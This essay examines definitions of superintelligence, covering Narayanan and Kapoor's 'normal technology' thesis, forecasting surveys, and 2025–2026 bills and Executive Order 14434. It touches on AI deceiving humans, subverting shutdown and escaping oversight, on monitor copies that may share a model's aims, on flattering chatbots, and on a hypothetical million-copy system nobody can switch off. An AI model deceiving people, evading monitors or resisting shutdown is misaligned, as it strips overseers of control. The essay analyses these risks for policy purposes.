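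Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take these precautions because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes, and they expect regulation to help where the market does not. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the leader in safety. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of the difference in success, but their evidence here comes from a handful of companies in one heavily watched industry. They also exclude military AI from the analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about power, since armies may want a machine precisely because it can act forcefully on its surroundings.

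The best reply to those who separate capability from power is that the two are not independent. A system that is good at finding software flaws or persuading people could use either skill to get around limits on its access. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) similarly disputes that AI is a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that defenders can use AI too.

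### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. Chess is an exception, because a player with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Under Genewein and colleagues' "human obsolescence" definition, superintelligence would require nearly every task to become like chess in this respect. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks will. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

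Their reason is that no forecaster can eliminate all error. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. The best possible forecaster says 70% and has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.88 bits, while a human team that says 60% averages 0.91 bits. No machine using the same information could beat the team by more than about 0.03 bits on average.

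Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting ability, so it would be a strange coincidence if we had reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because they never claimed that biology sets the limit of human ability. They argued that better polls, training and tools improve human forecasts, and that some of those improvements will come from AI.

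That is a fair answer on forecasting, but a small advantage can add up for someone who can use it often. A casino keeps less than 3% of the average bet at a single-zero roulette table and still makes a good profit. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many tests have been too easy to be very informative. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without prompting. Persuading a technician to switch off an alarm would be much harder.

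A more basic problem is that the comparison assumes the AI helping people will act in their interests. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both copies may have the same faults, and in the worst case the same aims. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler and more reliable systems could oversee more capable ones. This would avoid the problem of shared aims, but people would then be working with the weaker AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor would need to defend separately their claim that people with AI can keep up.

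### Whether any threshold brings sudden effects

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people will disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and that its arrival will not change much at first, because firms need decades to develop products, retrain staff, reorganise and adapt to new laws. They point out that the Roman Empire knew about steam power but did not have an industrial revolution. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly worked when engineers tested it and helped to end a war within weeks.

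Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No laboratory test could settle whether a system meets this definition. For example, an AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society allows it to run large experiments on people, which they hope and expect it will not. Definitions based on test performance have the opposite problem, since developers can build a system that passes the tests without being useful.

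Ajeya Cotra has questioned how firm these limits are. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan tells her that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations, which is slow. She asks what would happen if AI became better at applying what it learns in fields with plentiful data, such as programming, to fields where data is scarce. A system that started with most of the knowledge a job requires would spread much faster than one that needed years to learn each trade.

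Other people expect a sudden change in who holds power even if AI stays under human control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to use it to improve its AI further, pull away from its rivals and become able to disable their defences cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and that in 2025 Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

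As Bostrom pointed out, how much a six-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI takes over the research and capability starts to double every month, a developer six months ahead is 64 times as capable. People who disagree about dominance therefore mostly disagree about whether AI can speed up AI research that much.

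Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can improve itself without limit, but they admit they could be wrong. If it could, they write, there might be "some discontinuities in impact", and they recommend early warning systems. They are also turning their testing project into a way to detect when AI agents cross thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. Their guide describes these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient. They therefore accept that some thresholds matter, but reject the idea of a single general threshold that would be enough, by itself, to change the world once crossed.

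This position is more defensible than another statement in the guide, that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Good's definition is coherent, and nobody has shown that a machine could not meet it. More usefully, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, advised in 2026 that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why.

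### Evidence that effects lag behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow change is mostly about how people use the AI they already have. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

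A survey like this cannot show how much the chatbots helped. It counts a doctor who asked for one second opinion a year the same as one who asked every day, so use could have grown a lot even if the share of users stayed steady. AI models have also become much more capable since 2024, and the survey cannot show whether doctors still hold back.

Even people who use AI heavily may get less from it than its ability suggests. Suppose that coding makes up a share *s* of the work behind each new release of a program, and that AI makes coding *k* times as fast but leaves everything else unchanged. The number of releases is then multiplied by

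1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If coding is half the work of releasing software and AI makes it three times as fast, releases rise by 50%. Even if coding took no time, releases would only double, because people would still have to do the other half of the work. This example illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks. But the limit applies only while AI does nothing but code. A system that could also design, test and sell the software would not face it, so slow progress with coding tools would be weak evidence about a machine that beats people at everything.

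Effects can also change while capability stays the same. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users had to pick these models from a menu, and fewer than 1% did so on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose between kinds of model automatically, although most of the new users had already had access to their better answers.

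### Harm below the threshold

AI can also do harm when it is far from superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions chatbots that flatter their users and cases that people call "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers. A chatbot needs no superhuman ability to agree with somebody's delusions, so testing whether it surpassed the best humans would not have revealed this danger. By contrast, the use of AI to manipulate elections, which many people had thought imminent, had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

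Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a forecast in 2021 that went wrong in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in his essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that someone can roughly predict what AI will be able to do without knowing how it will affect society.

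Both sides can accept these examples. Narayanan and Kapoor can attribute the harm to how companies offered chatbots to the public, which companies and governments can change. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that we learn very little from a chatbot's flattery about a machine that could outthink everyone.

Such examples also don't show how the danger of losing control grows with capability. To find out, researchers would need to know how often weaker and stronger systems escape their limits under the same conditions, and how many attempts fail or go unnoticed. Without such figures, the remark in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" is too confident. The extinction argument is even harder to test, because harms that people survive and correct are not evidence for or against its last two steps.

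### How wording changes forecasts

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so much of the evidence about what one would do is expert opinion, which depends heavily on the question asked. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, asking separately about superintelligence and impact, and received 170 replies to 549 invitations. They avoided the phrase "human-level" and described a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The overall median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of such a machine and a 75% chance within thirty, but answers differed widely between the four groups surveyed.

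| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 30 years (median) | Extremely good outcome (mean) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 50% | 20% | 8% |

Participants at the philosophy conference and members of the Greek association had similar expectations about superintelligence, but the philosophy conference participants thought catastrophe was three times as likely. The AGI researchers were the most confident that superintelligence would come and the most worried about catastrophe, but they also gave a higher-than-average chance of an extremely good outcome.

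The groups were small, and many of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised. Some sceptics did not take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused and called the questionnaire biased. Respondents judged the impact of a human-level machine only, so their answers do not show how dangerous they thought a superintelligence would be.

AI Impacts found a much larger effect of wording in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation rather than every task, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

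Both versions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The change of wording still moved the forecast by 69 years, with no difference of opinion about any particular machine. That gap is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Perhaps "occupation" made the researchers think of a surgeon's or a priest's place in society, and so of a machine's effects, while "task" made them think only of its ability. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because the researchers considered several particular jobs before the question about all occupations.

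*Future progress in artificial intelligence* also includes results from an earlier poll, from 2006, that used different wording. Participants at a conference at Dartmouth College estimated when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and 41% answered "never". In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, only 4% said that the chance of a machine that could do most professions would never reach 50%.

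The two polls had different respondents and were taken more than five years apart, so the wording may explain only part of the gap. But "every other aspect of human intelligence" covers much that most professions never require, so one person could give both answers without contradiction.

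## What declarations, bills and government orders mean by superintelligence, 2025–2026

Changing the wording of a definition can move a forecast by decades with little direct harm, but a similar change in a criminal law could decide whether a programmer goes to prison. From October 2025, campaigners, members of Congress and President Trump used "superintelligence" in documents meant to change how people build or talk about AI. The campaigners meant a machine that outthinks everyone alive, while Trump's legal definition was broad enough to include a program that recommends films.

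### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the other signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The same words appear in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres.

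The preamble to the call for a prohibition describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though the call itself doesn't define the term. This is a capability definition similar to Bostrom's, but "all humans" makes clear that the machine has to outperform the best people and not only typical ones.

The preamble lists effects such as the loss of freedom and control, and possibly human extinction, as reasons for concern. Keeping them out of the definition was sensible, because the prohibition can end only if scientists agree that superintelligence would be built controllably. They could never agree on that if "superintelligence" meant AI that takes control away from people.

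The statement can leave "significantly" and "essentially all" vague because nobody has to enforce it, but lawmakers turning it into a statute have to be more precise.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

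1. It can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control or oversight.

A machine that only equals people would meet the cognitive requirement. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, summarizes the requirement as "superhuman cognitive performance", which would be harder to meet. The requirement about escaping control concerns what the machine could do to us, so the senators' definition combines capability with effects.

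Hawley and Blumenthal propose a federal testing programme rather than a ban on superintelligence. The programme would give Congress "empirical data", according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. It would cover "advanced" AI systems, which the bill defines as those trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer could therefore tell whether the law applied without deciding whether its system was a superintelligence.

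Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. In those three weeks, Sanders and his staff described what it would ban in at least three ways.

| Description | Capability | Joined by | Effect on humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's post on X, 3 September | "smarter than any human" | and | able to operate "independently beyond our control" |
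| Summary of the planned bill, 3 September | matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | or | able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, 23 September | exceeds human performance "across most domains" | or | able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The post appears in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The early summary is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The later wording is in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the press release.

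The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds", and from "a broad range" to "most", could matter a great deal. By late 2026 AI systems equalled or outperformed people at hundreds of tasks, which a prosecutor could reasonably call a broad range, so the wording of 3 September might have outlawed products already on sale. "Most domains" is harder to satisfy. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale compares AI with a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 got full marks in only two of its ten domains. Newer models would probably do better, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide human thought into domains before counting them.

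The word "or" also makes the proposed ban much wider than Hawley and Blumenthal's definition. The sealed system of case (c) would count because of its cognitive ability, whether or not anyone trusted the seal. A program that could only design an unstoppable plague might count because of its possible effects, but might not if the law required the AI itself to carry out the attack. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that the bill covers a system able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The press release omits those words.

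Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison for a person and dissolution for a company. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and its chances in a Republican-controlled Congress were poor.

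### MIRI's draft agreement

Late in 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. They define superintelligence as any AI with cognitive performance so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar offer capability and effects as alternative criteria, but MIRI's researchers use the effect to set how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent.

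This definition neatly replaces "greatly" with something that matters. It also excludes the asteroid and the doomsday machine, because neither thinks at a superhuman level. But inspectors would find it very hard to use. They would need to know how well humanity could defend itself as well as how well the machine could plan, and they could not check their answer by experiment.

MIRI's researchers proposed enforcement rules that do not depend on the definition of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training an AI with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the figure in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. It would also require governments to monitor large collections of AI chips, and would restrict research that might reduce the number of chips needed.

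### Executive Order 14434

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He said the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

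Donald Trump's executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, for now gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. A system does not have to surpass people to meet this definition. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the term covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the statute, such a system also takes in information about its surroundings, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

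A streaming service's recommendation program does all of this:

1. The company sets an objective, such as getting subscribers to watch more films.
2. The program takes in a record of what each subscriber has watched.
3. It builds a statistical model of their tastes.
4. It uses the model to recommend a film.

The program is therefore a Super Intelligence under the order, even if its recommendations are worse than a friend's. So are the Go program of case (a) and a bank's program for spotting stolen cards. The definition mentions performance and influence but sets no minimum for either, so it is neither a capability definition nor an effects definition of superintelligence in the usual sense.

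The order makes the risks that worry Sanders and Casar harder to discuss in official language, because an official who has to call every AI system a Super Intelligence needs another term for one that could outthink humanity. Statutes and earlier regulations keep their wording, so a federal lawyer may have to use the old and new terms in the same letter.

*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), concludes that the order changes very little for companies in the near future. The order places no obligations on them and has no penalties. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty.

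#### The proposed federal definition

The order's definition is meant to be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him proposed legislation with a new definition. Kratsios had to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, which only Congress can change.

Trump also wanted the new definition to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section. According to that section, today's leading systems "amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans achieve things that were previously impossible in science, medicine and other fields. These are mostly effects, all of them good, so a definition based on them would have almost the opposite emphasis from the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. It would also need a further condition to exclude tools such as microscopes, which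 also amplify human ingenuity.

News coverage in late November gave no indication that Kratsios had sent a proposal or that the White House had published one. As Arnold & Porter point out, the order does not require publication, so he may have met the deadline without telling the public.

#### The announcement about the SEC

On the day of the deadline, Trump complained on social media that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". Referring to "Super Intelligence", he wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reproduces the post.

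The SEC regulates US financial markets and oversees what public companies tell investors, but it has no obvious power over how other people, such as television presenters, talk. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details of the plan, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The report says the agency could define the term and warn companies that using a similar one would mislead investors, or its staff could question companies that kept writing "AI". A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including an analysis of costs and benefits. Companies might then sue, arguing that forcing them to use the government's preferred words violates the First Amendment.

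The only confirmed change at the SEC was in its language, and the executive order already required that change. On 9 November the agency announced that its chairman, Atkins, had spoken at a roundtable on data "in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026).

A binding rule that used the order's definition would probably confuse the investors the SEC exists to protect. For example, a supermarket chain that uses software to predict banana sales would have to tell shareholders that it relies on super intelligence.

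### What a law needs from a definition

A philosopher can define superintelligence without explaining how to recognise it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine clearly in 1965, and his argument didn't require a test for one. The definition in a law against building superintelligence must be one that people can apply before the system exists, because a ban that takes effect afterwards is too late. Somebody other than the developer must also be able to apply it, because a company might claim to investors that it has built a superintelligence but deny this to regulators.

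A law with criminal penalties also needs to give fair warning, because US courts can strike it down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes superintelligence as AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". This is adequate for his question of how such agents would change the legal system, but in a trial a defence lawyer could dispute at length what "generally" and "humans" mean.

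#### Thresholds of capability

Outsiders can test a system's capability, at least up to the human range. The main difficulty is that they can test a system only after it is built, and one that passes has already reached the level that the law forbids.

Regulators could partly solve this by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping the developer well below the limit. That works if ability grows gradually. But under definitions that require superiority at every task, a single advance in long-term memory could take an uneven system over the threshold, and the last test before that advance might give no warning. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" helps by including systems that are one step away, though inspectors then have to predict what a skilled programmer could do with the system, and how easily.

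AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a machine-generated summary of another executive order from 2026, mentions classified benchmarks for AI models. Secrecy helps because developers cannot train a model to pass or fail a test they have not seen. But a company cannot easily avoid exceeding a secret threshold, and it would be unfair to imprison its staff for doing so.

#### Thresholds of effect

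A law that defined superintelligence by its actual effects on humanity would come too late. A law that defined it by possible effects could apply in time, but nobody can safely test whether a machine is able to destroy humanity. An expert witness could say only whether it probably could, and experts disagree enormously about this.

Lawmakers can instead choose smaller harms that inspectors can test for, as the Sanders-Casar bill attempts to do with its list of precursor characteristics. Inspectors can test whether a system gives a chemist useful help with a nerve agent without letting anyone make it. Other items on the list are too broad unless the bill limits them further, because they would cover a poker program that bluffs and many ordinary programs that update themselves.

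California's and New York's laws on advanced AI instead refer to risks from AI conduct that would be a crime such as murder, extortion or theft if a human committed it, as Kolt notes. Courts have centuries of experience deciding what counts as theft, and they would not need to decide how intelligent the AI was. This approach is good for describing the harms that companies must guard against, but less useful for deciding which systems nobody may build, because a fairly simple program can help to steal money.

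#### Training compute

The amount of computation used in training is the easiest of these to check in advance. Suppose a company plans to use 50,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and would reach the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's limit of 10<sup>26</sup> in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. An inspector can estimate the total before training starts from the number of chips and the planned schedule, and later check it against the electricity bill.

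The number does not measure intelligence. A developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a weather model that only forecasts rain. A more serious problem is that methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after five years a developer will need only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach a level that once took 10<sup>26</sup>. A fixed limit would then miss systems it was meant to cover. Hawley and Blumenthal allow for this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition of "advanced" systems, subject to approval by Congress.

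A 2023 open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter used a specific model as the limit, but "powerful" could refer to a model's size, test scores or effects.

A compute limit is a proxy, like the blood alcohol limit for drivers. In many countries it is an offence to drive above that limit, even for someone who can still steer. Lawmakers accept that this is unfair to a few people because police can measure alcohol at the roadside and long experience of accidents shows roughly where the danger begins. Nobody has such experience with superintelligence, so it makes sense to use a compute limit as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does, to decide which systems outsiders should examine, rather than which systems are superintelligent.

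### One system under every text

Suppose a company trains a system that is as good as a typical expert in almost every profession, but never better than the best human. It can work for months without supervision. Customers and thieves make a million copies and run them on computers in fifty countries. Anyone who finds a copy can switch it off, but nobody knows where all the copies are. This is case (f) with the added problem that people cannot easily shut the system down.

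| Text | Does it cover the system? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | It does not outperform all humans |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Only if it could also change itself to get around human control | It meets the requirements for autonomy and human-level performance |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September | Yes | It matches human performance across a broad range of tasks |
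| Sanders-Casar press release, 23 September | Yes if "human" means an ordinary person, uncertain if it means an expert | It exceeds most people, but not most specialists in their own fields |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Probably not under the definition | Its performance is not superhuman, though the compute limit might still forbid its training |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | It makes predictions, recommendations and decisions |

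If a court treated the million copies as one AI, they might satisfy the Sanders-Casar clause about disempowering humanity, or even MIRI's definition. None of the published descriptions of these texts explains how to count copies. The Statement's signatories would presumably also be alarmed by the system, but the Statement's wording does not cover it.

Being hard to shut down makes little difference to these verdicts. The Sanders-Casar summary comes closest to addressing it, because the new federal agency would supervise the removal of capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists this among the capabilities that the bill would prohibit. But our system might obey every shutdown command it received and still be hard to shut down, because nobody can send the command to every copy. If investigators deleted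 99.9% of a million copies, a thousand would remain, and if the number of copies could double each day, there would be a million again in ten days.

An inspector who tested the system before its release would find one obedient copy in one building. No test of the system's intelligence would reveal how many copies will exist or who will hold them, because that depends on what people do later. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced AI to the public. Before granting approval, officials could ask how many copies a company plans to allow, who will be able to make more, and how anyone would recall them.
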